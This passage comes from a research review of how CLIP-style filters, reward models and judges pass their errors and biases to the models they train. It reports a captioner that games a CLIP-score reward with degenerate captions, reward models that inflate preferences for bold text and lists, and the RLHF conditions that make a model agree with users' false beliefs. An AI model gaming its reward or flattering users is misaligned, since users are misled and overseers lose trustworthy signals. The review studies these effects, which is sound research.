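| The data behind OpenAI's CLIP | 75.5 | 61.7 |
| DataComp-1B | 79.2 | 66.3 |
| DFN-2B | 81.4 | 66.9 |

Models trained on DFN-2B beat those trained on DataComp-1B by 2.2 points on ImageNet but by only 0.6 points on average across 38 tasks. The filter had trained on ImageNet, so it may have favoured images that resemble ImageNet's. The 38 tasks test classification and retrieval, and models can do well on them without knowing which property belongs to which object. The study's closest test of compositionality is GQA, where a question-answering model scored 31.3% with an encoder trained on DFN-2B and 30.0% with OpenAI's, so the filter did no visible harm there.

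Fang and colleagues applied the same filter to a larger pool to make DFN-5B, and trained a ViT-H/14 encoder on it. Ouali and colleagues later used an encoder of this kind to rank the captions for CLIP-DPO. The filter started from the weights of OpenAI's CLIP, so CLIP's errors could have passed through the filter and the encoder into the preference labels. Errors could have followed a similar path through LAION-2B, because its pairs were selected using OpenAI's CLIP and one of the other scoring models in the CLIP-DPO comparison was trained on them.

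Nobody has measured whether any particular error passed all the way from the original model to its descendants. In the CLIP-DPO comparison, both descendants produced better preference data than OpenAI's own ViT-L/14, though they were also larger. Their shared ancestry is still a reason not to treat agreement between such encoders as independent confirmation.

### What filtering can correct

Pareek, Oh and Du (2025), in *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, explain mathematically why filtering helps even when the filter has learned from the same messy data. In their model, an image and its caption are each a noisy view of $r$ hidden features. In a share $\eta$ of the $n$ pairs, the image and caption have the same features. In the rest, the caption's features are drawn independently of the image's, as if someone had attached a caption at random.

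A simple linear encoder trains on half of the pairs and scores the other half. A second encoder then trains on the pairs that score above a cutoff. The error is the distance between the features the encoder has learned and the true ones. Leaving out constants and factors that both cases share, the results are

$$\text{without filtering: } \frac{1}{\eta\sqrt n},\qquad \text{with filtering: at most } \min\left\{\frac{1}{\sqrt{\eta n}},\ \frac{r}{\sqrt n}\right\}.$$

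If a tenth of the pairs match, an unfiltered model needs about 100 times as many pairs as it would with clean data. With filtering, it needs about ten times as many. The result requires $n$ to be large compared with $1/\eta^2$, since otherwise the first encoder learns too little to be useful.

The filter works because matched pairs score $r$ on average and mismatched pairs score 0. A cutoff of $r/2$ separates most of them and gives the first bound. A cutoff of 0 gives the second bound, which doesn't depend on $\eta$. This cutoff keeps about half of the mismatched pairs, but these are the ones whose features agree, so they still help the second encoder.

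A blind spot doesn't fit these assumptions. Suppose there are 16 features and a caption gets only one backwards, such as who is riding what. Its expected score falls from 16 to 14, still far above the cutoff of 8. Scores of fully correct pairs have a standard deviation of at least 5.7 in this model, so a drop of 2 is hard to notice. The filter therefore keeps captions that are wrong in one detail, even though it removes captions that belong to other images. Pareek and colleagues also warn that filtering can worsen bias by selecting some subpopulations more than others.

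In Fang and colleagues' mixing experiment, accuracy fell more slowly with filtering than without as the share of clean data shrank. This result has been cited as support from real data, while Fang and colleagues emphasized how quickly the filter lost most of its value. Both descriptions can be right, because a filter can slow the decline without providing a large benefit.

### The highest scores do not mark the most useful pairs

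In *INFCLIP*, Ki and Chung (2026) sorted image-text pairs by CLIP score and trained separate models on bands that each held 10% of the pairs. Bands in the middle of the range produced better models than the highest band, so a higher score doesn't always mean a better training example. The lowest-scoring pairs were often mismatched, while the highest-scoring pairs could be trivial. Text inside an image can also raise the score, as with the picture books in the study of infants.

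In another experiment, Ki and Chung removed the pairs with the highest CLIP scores from a collection of about three million and retrained. A model trained on the full collection reached 16.37% on ImageNet. Removing the top 10% lowered this to 14.85%, and removing a random 10% lowered it to 15.04%, so the top tenth was about as useful as a random tenth. Removing the top 20% lowered it to 12.93%, compared with 14.58% for a random 20%, which suggests that the second tenth was more useful than the first.

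The strictness of the filter also matters. Ki and Chung repeated the selection on a small version of DataComp, using the same number of training steps each time. They compared the CLIP score with their own measure, InfCLIP, which estimates how much training on a pair would help the model match a chosen set of target examples.

| Share of pairs kept | ImageNet accuracy, selected by CLIP score (%) | ImageNet accuracy, selected by InfCLIP (%) |
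|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.54 | 7.78 |
| 10% | 3.70 | 10.82 |
| 20% | 7.31 | 12.28 |
| 100% (no filter) | 4.56 | 4.56 |

Keeping the top 20% by CLIP score was better than no filter, but keeping the top 5% was much worse. Training on only 5% of the pairs repeats each one 20 times as often, but repetition alone can't explain the loss, because the 5% that InfCLIP selected was repeated just as often without as large a loss.

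The mathematics of contrastive training suggests why very high scores may add little. Let $p_{ik}$ be the probability with which the encoder matches image $i$ to caption $k$, and $y_k$ the vector of caption $k$. The pull on the image's vector is proportional to

$$y_i-\sum_k p_{ik}\,y_k.$$

When the encoder already gives the right caption a probability near 1, the sum nearly equals $y_i$, so the pull almost disappears. If any encoder can easily match a pair, that pair stops contributing early in training.

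InfCLIP does better partly because its targets came from ImageNet, the same test that the table reports. When the researchers kept 20% of the three-million-pair collection, replacing those targets with COCO photographs lowered ImageNet accuracy from 14.71% to 10.82% but raised a measure of image search on COCO from 20.66 to 23.25, so the best data depends on what the model is for. Ki and Chung also acknowledge that, because their method relies on a pretrained encoder, it may undervalue examples from areas that the encoder represents poorly.

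Similarly, in an experiment by Qiu and colleagues, the preference pairs with the largest CLIP score differences did the least to reduce hallucinations on one benchmark.

### When keeping everything works better

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) challenge filtering itself, though for text rather than images. They made five filtered versions of a Common Crawl sample of about 670 million tokens. The mildest filter kept about half of the text and the strictest kept 2.1%. They then trained language models of many sizes for different lengths of time and measured how well the models predicted text from three other collections.

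The unfiltered sample was the worst choice with little computation, but it was better than all five filtered versions when the model had at least 330 million parameters and enough training. There was no sign that the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, would ever do better with no filter than with any of the four milder filters.

Extrapolating from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, the researchers predict that for a collection of 240 trillion tokens, training on unfiltered data would overtake training on data selected by one standard filter at around $10^{30}$ operations. That is about 2,000 times the $5\times10^{26}$ operations they estimate for the largest training runs. Filtering therefore still makes sense for developers with limited compute, which is consistent with the improvement from keeping 20% of DataComp's pairs.

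Mohri and colleagues added strings of random letters to the training data, and separately added documents with their words in random order. The larger models lost little from the random strings, and with enough training they improved when the scrambled documents were included. Scrambled documents still show which words occur together, such as "Paris", "capital" and "France".

They expect a different result for text that looks normal but is wrong. A model that sees "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough should learn the wrong capital. They did not train models on such text, but they checked how common it is by searching the web sample for documents related to test questions. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 documents supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. Web text may be safe to leave unfiltered mainly because such false statements are rare.

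A reversed preference label is more like the sentence about Copenhagen than like random letters. The model cannot ignore it as junk, because it has the same form as a correct label but points to a wrong answer. So the finding that large models tolerate unfiltered text is little reason to keep unreliable preference pairs, though it does weaken the case for removing examples only because their style or topic scores badly.

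### What text classifiers treat as quality

Developers of language models often filter web text with a quality classifier. They train it to distinguish a small collection of good documents from ordinary web text, then keep the web documents that score highest. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) shows that, contrary to a common assumption, the selected text often doesn't resemble the good collection.

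An ideal classifier of this kind gives document $x$ the score

$$s(x)=\frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x)+p_{\text{web}}(x)},$$

where the two probabilities say how common such a document is in each collection. The ranking depends on their ratio. Suppose textbook exercises make up 10% of the good collection and 1% of the web text, while explanatory articles make up 40% and 20%. The exercises score 0.91 and the articles 0.67. A filter that keeps only the top 1% would select nothing but exercises, although articles are four times as common in the good collection.

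Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on data selected by an increasingly strict filter. Accuracy on a set of science questions generally rose as the filter became stricter. But for four of the five good collections they tried, the models' ability to predict the text improved at first and then declined. For two of them, the strictest filters left the models worse at prediction than no filter did. When the researchers divided one good collection by score, prediction kept improving for the documents least like web text and became much worse for those most like it.

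The same effect can be useful. Nait Saada and colleagues filtered web text to make a large "good" collection, then filtered the web again using that collection as the reference. A model trained on the second selection answered 53.8% of the science questions correctly, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the large collection. They conclude that such filters help mainly by removing bad text, and that the filters' scores are closer to a measure of style or subject than of general quality. A developer who checked only the science questions would not notice what the model had lost in exchange for this improvement.

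### When the filter also grades the result

Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores text for toxicity. Researchers have used it to remove toxic text from training data and to test the models trained on what remains. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service, which will close at the end of 2026. The review found 29 that used it to filter training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

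In Jigsaw's own early tests, the service gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score because the sentence names an identity. The service can also mistake replies that oppose hate speech for hate speech, and it misses hateful remarks that depend on background knowledge. A filter with these errors removes harmless text about gay people and keeps some veiled abuse.

A model trained on the filtered text may then write less about gay people but just as much veiled abuse. If Perspective also grades the model, neither problem lowers its grade, and avoiding the subject can even raise it. Hartmann and colleagues write that this arrangement rewards errors "rather than catching them". Their review establishes that researchers used Perspective for both filtering and grading, but it doesn't measure how much any one model changed as a result.

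Jigsaw also retrained the scoring model over time without numbering the versions, so researchers could not tell which version had produced a score. When one team rescored a standard set of prompts, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a widely used benchmark.

Perspective and CLIP work very differently, yet both are more likely to reject text that mentions gay people. Using two filters in a row may therefore remove more of the same material. Using a different model for the final test is safer only if that model also makes different errors.

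## Has a trained model been shown to take over a contrastive encoder's blind spot?

Researchers have shown this only in part. Controlled experiments show that a model trained with a CLIP score as its reward picks up faults that the score does not penalize. Where CLIP only selects the training data, researchers have shown separately that CLIP favours a certain kind of example and that a model trained on such examples acquires the matching tendency, but they have usually not run a comparison that links the two findings.

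A complete test would train two copies of the same model, each on data chosen by a different scoring model. Only one of the scoring models would have a particular blind spot, and the test would measure the resulting error in both copies. The evidence below starts with studies that differ greatly from this test and moves towards preference data sorted by CLIP.

### Errors that come through a shared image encoder

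*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), which introduced the MMVP benchmark, documents mistakes that reach a model through CLIP's image encoder rather than through training data that CLIP selected. The researchers looked for pairs of images to which CLIP gives nearly the same vector (cosine similarity above 0.95) but which DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, clearly separates (below 0.6). They wrote simple questions about the differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right, and gave a model credit for a pair only if it answered both questions correctly. People answered 95.7% of the 300 questions correctly. In late 2023, every model tested except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

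The researchers then sorted the differences into nine kinds, including orientation, number, position, colour and viewpoint, and tested contrastive encoders on 15 pairs of each kind. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both contain CLIP's image encoder, tended to fail on the same kinds of difference as CLIP, with a correlation above 0.7 for both models.

With only nine data points, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07 to 0.93. The correlation may also arise partly because some kinds of difference are hard for any model, whatever its encoder. An experiment in the same paper is stronger evidence. The researchers retrained LLaVA, the predecessor of LLaVA-1.5, with the same data and settings but gave it DINOv2's features alongside CLIP's. Its MMVP score rose from 5.5% to 16.7%, while CLIP features at a higher resolution raised it only to 6.0%. With LLaVA-1.5, the gain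 was smaller, from 24.7% to 28.0%. The benchmark favours DINOv2 because it consists of pairs that DINOv2 can tell apart. But the training data stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from the encoder.

This route confounds studies of data selection such as CLIP-DPO, because the trained model's own encoder could explain any error the model shares with CLIP. Comparing the model before and after training only partly solves this, because further training can change how much a model relies on its image encoder even if the labels are random. A study therefore also needs a copy trained on the same pairs with random labels. Using a trained model with a different kind of encoder would further reduce the confound.

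The encoder scores may also help explain the CLIP-DPO comparison of scoring models. OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which did worst in that comparison, got about 20% of the pairs in the encoder test right. ViT-H/14 DFN, which did best, got between 35% and 39%, depending on image resolution. This fits the idea that a scoring model with fewer blind spots gives better labels, but the DFN encoder is also larger and better at recognizing objects, and either advantage could explain the result.

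### When a CLIP score is the reward for captions

*Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) clearly shows that a fault in CLIP's scoring can produce a fault in a trained model. The researchers trained a captioning model to imitate human captions of COCO photographs, then continued training with different rewards. One reward was CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches human-written captions. Another was the CLIP score alone.

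With the CLIP score alone, the captions degenerated. One caption for a view of parked aircraft mentions the planes, the terminal and the fog, then ends with "a terminal window motion position area motionn". The last column of the table shows how often a CLIP model, given only the caption, ranked the right photograph first.

| Reward | CLIP score (× 2.5) | CIDEr | Right photograph first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
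| None (imitation only) | 0.758 | 110.3 | 21.8 |
| CIDEr | 0.759 | 124.9 | 20.9 |
| CLIP score | 0.860 | 11.2 | 42.5 |
| CLIP score and grammar | 0.793 | 71.0 | 35.8 |

The degenerate captions scored highest on both CLIP-based measures. They scored above even the human captions, from which the CLIP model found the right photograph only 29.5% of the time. These measures share the reward's blind spot, so they cannot detect the damage. The damage does show up as a drop in CIDEr scores, although part of that drop reflects extra detail that the human captions leave out.

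The CLIP score did not drop for garbled text because CLIP's training batches contained hardly any wrong captions that were garbled versions of the right one. A caption that lists many words matching the image can therefore outscore a grammatical sentence.

To fix this, the researchers made broken captions by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words. They trained CLIP's text encoder, with a small added network, to tell the broken captions from intact ones. The new reward was twice the CLIP score plus the estimated probability that the caption was grammatical. Most of the repetition disappeared, and the CIDEr score regained more than half of what it had lost. The original reward must have caused the fault, because the photographs and the captioning model stayed the same and only the reward changed.

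Bad grammar is a different fault from a false relation between objects, and on relations the study has only a comparison by human raters. They preferred captions from the model trained with the repaired reward over captions from the model that only imitated people by 57.2% to 36.8% on attributes and by 52.8% to 35.0% on background, but only by 44.6% to 44.2% on relations. A reward that is barely sensitive to relations would produce this pattern. The captioning model failed to improve on relations, but the raters' choices give no sign that it learned to describe them wrongly.

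Results from a direct reward also don't carry over to data selection without adjustment. A model that has learned from human captions would almost never write the caption about the aircraft, so a script that ranks five of its captions would have no such caption to rank highly. A direct reward leads a model to such captions in small steps. At each step, the model writes two captions for a photograph by different search methods, and training makes the first more likely if it outscores the second and less likely if it doesn't. If one superfluous but fitting word raises the score slightly, such words become more common, and soon the model writes captions with two of them. Methods that generate new pairs after every round of training, such as Zhou and colleagues', lie somewhere between a direct reward and a fixed set of pairs.

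### Social bias in rewards for images and videos

HPS, like PickScore, is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between images. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether optimizing an image for such a model's score changes who appears in it.

The generators in the study turn random noise into an image. The researchers adjusted only the noise to raise the image's score and did not train the generators. The prompts named an occupation but no race or gender, and the researchers picked starting noise that produced a person from a particular group. After they optimized the noise for the CLIP score, a classifier labelled 36.2% of the initially non-White people as White. When they optimized for HPS, it labelled 89.2% as White. With CLIP, the classifier also relabelled more than a quarter of the women as men.

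The classifier is a weak point because it relies on CLIP's vectors, as did the race labels in Hong and colleagues' audit. An adjustment that raises one CLIP model's score might change how another CLIP model classifies a person without changing the race a human viewer would perceive. The starting noise was also unusual for these generators, which tend to show the same groups by default, so any disturbance might bring the default back. But when the researchers lowered the score instead of raising it, non-White people mostly stayed non-White, which counts against this second explanation.

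In a separate test without the classifier, Abdel Magid and colleagues scored sets of images that differ mainly in the race and gender of the person shown. CLIP generally ranked images of Black people last, though its preferences were weaker than those of HPS.

In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one video generator with different scoring models. The gender of the people in its videos shifted according to whether the scoring model favoured men or women. The human choices behind these scoring models lean in different directions. Given one image of a man and one of a woman doing the same activity, raters in the HPS data tended to choose the man for 18 of 26 activities, while raters in the PickScore data tended to choose the woman for 11 of 18.

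Three image-language models labelled the people in the videos, and their gender labels had a correlation of 0.89 with human labels, so this study does not rely on CLIP to evaluate CLIP. The scoring models differ in more than their preference for men or women, so there is some doubt about the cause. To address this, the researchers also trained scoring models on data with a deliberately altered mix of people, and report that this steered the generator too.

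Published video generators show the same tendency less clearly. Cai and colleagues compared two generators tuned with HPS to their untuned versions. For prompts that gave an ethnicity but no gender, the share of men rose from about 74% to 76% in the first and from 88% to 92% in the second. The second generator's developers also used two other scoring models, so HPS may not be responsible for that rise. White people became slightly more common in one generator and less common in the other.

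These experiments are good evidence that a scoring model's systematic preference can reach the model it trains. But that preference came from the people who chose the images, and contrastive training alone would not have produced it. For errors that contrastive training does produce, Li and colleagues measured how well CLIP scores select among finished images. They generated 12 images for each of 160 difficult prompts about objects, numbers, colours and positions. A random pick passed an automatic check 76.5% of the time, and a perfect selector would have reached 95.6%. Picking the image with the highest CLIP score gained 3.0 points over a random pick, which is hard to distinguish from no effect with so few prompts. A generator trained on such choices would probably get a weak signal about composition rather than a reversed one.

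### Text inside images: from the filter to a new encoder

CLIP gives a high score to a book cover paired with a caption that repeats the title, even if the picture shows nothing else of interest. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) studied this tendency in LAION-2B, a dataset its creators had filtered with OpenAI's CLIP. They ran text recognition on almost 2 billion of its images. About 54.6% contained text, and in a third of all the images, at least one word of that text also appeared in the caption. These "parrot captions" were especially common among the 5% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores.

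To test whether the text caused the high scores, Lin and colleagues erased it and filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels. The average CLIP score fell from 0.336 to 0.297. When they instead erased areas shaped like another image's text, the score fell only to 0.326, so most of the first drop came from losing the words. The average without text is still above LAION's cutoff of 0.28, which suggests that many of these pairs would have passed the filter anyway.

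The researchers then trained new encoders on 12 million pairs each. The table shows their accuracy at recognizing objects in ImageNet photographs.

| Training images | ResNet-50 (%) | ViT-B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from LAION-2B | 36.0 | 31.4 |
| Only images without text | 40.9 | 37.0 |
| Only images with text | 12.9 | 12.9 |

The encoders trained only on images with text were the worst at recognizing objects and the best at matching a word to a picture of that word. Text in an image did little harm unless it repeated the caption. In a smaller experiment, a ResNet-50 encoder trained on 3 million pairs reached 19.3% accuracy when the text in the images shared no words with the captions, close to the 20.4% for randomly chosen pairs. Accuracy was 1.2% when every word of the caption appeared in the image.

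Lin and colleagues also grouped image-caption pairs by how much the CLIP score fell when they erased the text in the image. Pairs whose score fell by at least 0.3 had an average CLIP score of 0.376, and an encoder trained on them reached 0.9% accuracy on ImageNet. Pairs whose score rose had a lower average of 0.319, but an encoder trained on them reached 18.1%. A filter that favors the first group for its higher scores would select much worse training data.

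The tendency also appears in models other than contrastive encoders, and it can be useful. The researchers also trained BLIP, a model that can write captions and answer questions. After pretraining on images that contain text, BLIP correctly answered 19.1% of questions about text in images, compared with 15.4% after pretraining on a random selection of images. Its accuracy on general questions about images was lower, at 68.9% instead of 71.1%.

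An unfiltered comparison is missing, because even the "random" selection came from LAION-2B, which CLIP had already filtered. Lin and colleagues did test some encoders trained on unfiltered data from DataComp. They rendered single words as images and measured the average similarity between each image and its word.

| Encoder | Training pairs | Selected with CLIP? | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
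| Lin and colleagues' text-free encoder | 100 million | Yes, after removing images with text | 0.163 |
| DataComp, medium pool | 128 million | No | 0.268 |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 400 million | No | 0.317 |
| DataComp, large pool | 1.28 billion | No | 0.338 |
| OpenCLIP, trained on LAION-2B | 2 billion | Yes | 0.368 |

Unfiltered web data is evidently enough to teach an encoder to spot text. The encoder trained on LAION-2B has the highest similarity, which is consistent with the filter strengthening this tendency, but it also had the most data. Small gaps between rows mean little because encoders spread their scores differently. CC12M, which developers assembled by rules without CLIP, gives similarly indirect support for the filter's effect. In CC12M, 6.2% of caption words also appear in the image, compared with 15.4% in LAION-2B, but the collections' rules differ in other ways too.

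*T-MARS* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) provides a better-controlled comparison. Its method finds the text in an image, covers it with the average colour of the surrounding pixels and computes the CLIP score between the covered image and its caption. It drops the lowest-scoring pairs and trains on the rest with their original images, so the covering affects only which pairs remain.

One experiment started from 64 million LAION pairs and kept half of them, either by the ordinary CLIP score or by the score with the text in the images covered. Two encoders, one for each subset, trained for the same number of steps. The ordinary score gave 25.7% accuracy on ImageNet, slightly below the 26.3% from using all the pairs, while covering the text gave 32.5%. On DataComp's medium scale, an unfiltered pool of 128 million pairs, accuracy was 17.6% without a filter, 27.3% with the standard CLIP filter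 and 33.0% with the text covered, although the last filter also kept fewer pairs.

The experiment on LAION comes close to the complete test. It compares two selections of equal size that differ only in whether text could influence the score. The encoder trained on the selection where text could influence the score was worse at recognizing objects. But Maini and colleagues did not measure how strongly their encoders respond to text, so the result shows that the filter's weakness did harm but doesn't show that the new encoder has the same weakness. Running their encoders through Lin and colleagues' test with rendered words would measure this.

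A manual check of 500 LAION pairs suggests that the covering works as intended, but that the method also discards some useful pairs. Text was the only connection between image and caption in 103 pairs, and the method removed 95 of these. It also removed 76 of the 234 pairs in which the caption described an image without any text. In an experiment with artificial data, adding images whose only connection to the caption was text lowered accuracy about as much as adding images with the wrong caption.

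### Preference pairs that CLIP can and cannot tell apart

The text experiments concern pretraining. In the most relevant experiment for preference data, Li and colleagues trained separate reward models on edits that CLIP could and could not detect. Each reward model was a head, a single layer of weights on top of a frozen Qwen3-VL model. It learned to score a web caption above an edited copy in which, for example, a red fence had become blue. The researchers ranked the edits by how far each lowered the CLIP score, then trained one head on the quarter with the largest drops and another on the quarter with the smallest.

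The original caption was always the preferred one, so CLIP affected only which comparisons each head learned from, not the labels. The experiment therefore tests the effect of missing examples, such as those that CLIP-DPO removes by requiring a minimum score difference.

The two heads scored about the same on a general benchmark (59.7% and 60.3%), but one was better at judging hallucinations (78.4% to 72.0%) and the other at judging reasoning (63.4% to 56.8%). The head that was better on hallucinations is probably the one trained on edits that CLIP could detect. In a repeat with a larger Qwen3-VL model, the head trained on those edits also did better on hallucinations, by 76.5% to 72.1%.

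Li and colleagues explain this with a formula for the weights of such a head. Let $h^+$ and $h^-$ be the frozen model's features for the preferred and the rejected caption, and $d=h^+-h^-$ their difference. With an ordinary penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights, the best weights $w$ satisfy

$$w=\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,\sigma(-\beta\,w\cdot d)\;d\,\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training comparisons and $\beta$ scales the reward gap. The factor $\sigma(-\beta\,w\cdot d)$ is the probability that the head still assigns to the wrong order. The weights are therefore an average of the differences in the training comparisons, with more influence for those that the head hasn't yet learned.

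Two reward models can get the same score on a benchmark and still reward different things. Suppose the features have only two directions, one for colour and one for position. If CLIP detects only changes of colour, every comparison it keeps has a $d$ along the colour direction, and a head trained on those comparisons gives position no weight. A head trained on the remaining comparisons gives colour no weight. Both heads would get full marks on a benchmark whose wrong answers have both the wrong colour and the wrong position, but the first head could only guess on answers where only the position is wrong.

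The formula is exact only for a linear head with a fixed penalty. Li and colleagues used an optimizer that does not quite follow it, and training all of a model's layers can also change the features. Another of their results fits the explanation, however. They trained a full model only to prefer an image's own caption over captions of other images, which is also CLIP's training task. The model got 99% of these comparisons right but scored 55.9% on the general benchmark, no better than the untrained model's 56.3%.

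The experiment with the two heads shows that sorting comparisons by CLIP's sensitivity changes what a reward model learns, but it doesn't show that the reward model inherits CLIP's blind spots. Showing that would require the head trained on detectable edits to fail on hallucinations that CLIP cannot detect. The benchmark does not separate those from other hallucinations, and this head was probably better than the other at judging hallucinations overall.

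The sorting also depended at least partly on where the edit fell in the caption, rather than on compositionality. The captions averaged 150 words, and in 43% of the comparisons the edit came after CLIP's limit of 77 tokens, so the CLIP score could not change. The researchers drew the undetectable edits from this group. One head may therefore have learned from edits near the start of a caption and the other from edits near the end. A late edit also changes fewer of the features that the head averages, because Qwen3-VL processes text from left to right.

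The results come from single training runs, and the reversal on reasoning is less certain than the gap on hallucinations. If the two scores in each comparison came from independent samples, the 6.4-point gap over 749 hallucination questions would be about 2.9 standard errors, and the 6.6-point gap over 317 reasoning questions about 1.7.

Choosing whole captions by CLIP score had little effect. Li and colleagues trained heads on the captions with the highest scores, on a random quarter of the captions, and on those with the lowest scores. The heads scored 68.5%, 69.8% and 67.8%, respectively, on the general benchmark, so the CLIP filter did no better than random selection. On a second benchmark, they scored 67.0%, 68.6% and 68.2%.

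An unintended difference between preferred and rejected answers mattered far more. The researchers trained another head to prefer human captions over a model's captions of the same images. It scored 36.0% on the general benchmark, where guessing gives 50%. When choosing among a model's captions, it picked ones with invented objects more often than random choice did in all four tests. It had learned to recognize human authorship, which doesn't help in comparing two captions by a model. CLIP was not used here, but a CLIP ranking that favours a certain style could create the same kind of difference between preferred and rejected answers.

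Li and colleagues also trained a model that writes answers, using DPO on a small Qwen3-VL model with pairs of its own outputs. In one version, each pair was the highest- and lowest-scoring of several candidates, as scored by one of their reward heads. In another, the pairs and their order were random, which provides a control that CLIP-DPO lacks.

| Training pairs | Captions with an invented object (%) | Invented objects among all objects mentioned (%) | Average length (words) |
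|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 44.6 | 8.3 | 245 |
| Random | 41.2 | 8.2 | 245 |
| Picked by the reward head | 39.0 | 7.9 | 228 |

Training on random pairs produced more than half of the reduction in captions with an invented object. The remaining 2.2 points could be due to chance, since the test had only 500 captions, or to shorter captions, which leave less room for an invented object. In a similar experiment with an image generator, every version trained on selected images came within two points of its control trained on random images.

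The scoring model may still matter in other settings. The reward head was not CLIP, and the training was brief, with the DPO loss falling only from 0.69, its value when a model has learned no preference, to between 0.64 and 0.68. In a run this short, a scoring model's errors would probably have been as hard to detect as its good choices.

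## Do reward models and language-model judges pass on their errors too?

Reward models and language-model judges do pass on their errors. For one simple error, a preference for certain formatting, researchers have come close to running the complete test that is missing for CLIP. Other errors transfer weakly, or only between closely related models.

### Bold text and lists

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, traced a formatting preference from the labels to the reward model and then to the trained model. From a set of paired chatbot answers, they deleted every answer with bold text or lists, so the labels held no direct evidence about either format. They then added a small number of pairs whose answers differed only in formatting, with the formatted answer marked as preferred. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 new pairs of this kind for each format.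 A reward model that ignores formatting should choose the formatted answer about half the time.

| Added pairs (share of the data) | Reward model chooses bold (%) | Reward model chooses the list (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| 0.14% | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| 0.35% | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.70% | 88.0 | 77.5 |

The original dataset had 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500. The added pairs' rarity did little to limit their effect, even though the reward model went through the data only once. Nothing else in the data contradicted them, and bold text is very easy for a network to detect. A false relation between two objects might take many more examples to learn.

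Zhang and colleagues then had a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters write five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts. Four reward models, which differed only in the examples added to their training data, each picked the best and worst answer to every prompt. The researchers used DPO to train a separate copy of the Llama model on each reward model's picks. All four copies used more bold text and lists than the original. The copy whose reward model had seen extra bold examples shifted further toward bold than the copy with the unmodified reward model. Both copies began as the same model and had the same candidate answers, so the difference between them must come from the reward models.

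The effect was stronger when the trained model kept writing new answers for the reward model to label. After one round on 20,000 pairs, the trained model was about as biased as one trained on a fixed set of 60,000, and later rounds made it more biased. Training directly on the reward also produced more bias than training on the fixed set, which fits the gradual drift of the captioning model trained on a CLIP score.

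A reward model can also turn a mild tendency in its labels into a strong one. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train four open reward models. When only one answer had a list-like structure, annotators preferred it 65.5% of the time. The researchers report that models chose the structured answer 89.5% of the time on pairs rewritten to differ mainly in structure.

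People also tended to like the structured versions of the rewritten answers, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. But we should expect some exaggeration even from a reward model that fits its labels perfectly. A 65.5% preference corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.655/0.345) ≈ 0.64. If two answers are otherwise equal, the structured one always scores 0.64 higher, so a script that marks the higher score as preferred chooses it every time. This makes the new labels far more one-sided than the human labels used to train the reward model.

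Bharadwaj and colleagues compared how length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness relate to the choices of reward models and people. On average, these features had a correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Reward models and people agreed most on structure. The study measured these preferences in the scoring models, so the results don't show how much of each would reach a trained model.

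### Agreement with a mistaken user

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives the condition under which training on a reward makes sycophancy worse.

Suppose the user has stated a false belief and the starting model agrees with it with probability $p$. The best model for the goal behind DPO multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the total to 1, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the reward change the model more. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing answers and $m_0$ its average over correcting ones. The probability of agreeing then changes by

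$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}.$$

When the reward has a weak influence, this is approximately $p(1-p)\Delta/\beta$, where $\Delta$ is the mean reward of agreeing answers minus the mean reward of correcting ones. Sycophancy therefore rises if agreeing answers have the higher mean reward.

For example, if every agreeing answer earns 0.2 more than every correcting answer and $\beta=0.1$, the odds of agreeing are multiplied by $e^2\approx7.4$. A model that agreed 30% of the time would end up agreeing 76% of the time, while one that agreed 1% of the time would reach only 7%. A starting model that almost always gives the correct answer, whatever the user believes, would therefore change little.

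With a stronger influence, the mean gap no longer determines whether sycophancy rises or falls. A few agreeing answers with very high rewards can dominate $m_1$ and raise sycophancy even when correcting answers have a higher average reward.

The gap depends on comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, because only these give information about the relative reward of the two groups. Let $P$ be the probability that annotators prefer the agreeing answer in such a pair. If the Bradley-Terry model can fit their preferences, $\Delta$ equals the average of $\ln(P/(1-P))$ over these pairs. This extends the earlier label-accuracy calculation, which assumed one reward gap for all pairs of a type.

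The average log-odds of preferring agreement can be negative even when most labels favour agreement. If annotators prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine tenths of the pairs and 1% of the time in the rest, they choose agreement in 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09. The learned reward therefore favours correction on average, because a few strong preferences for correction outweigh many mild preferences for agreement.

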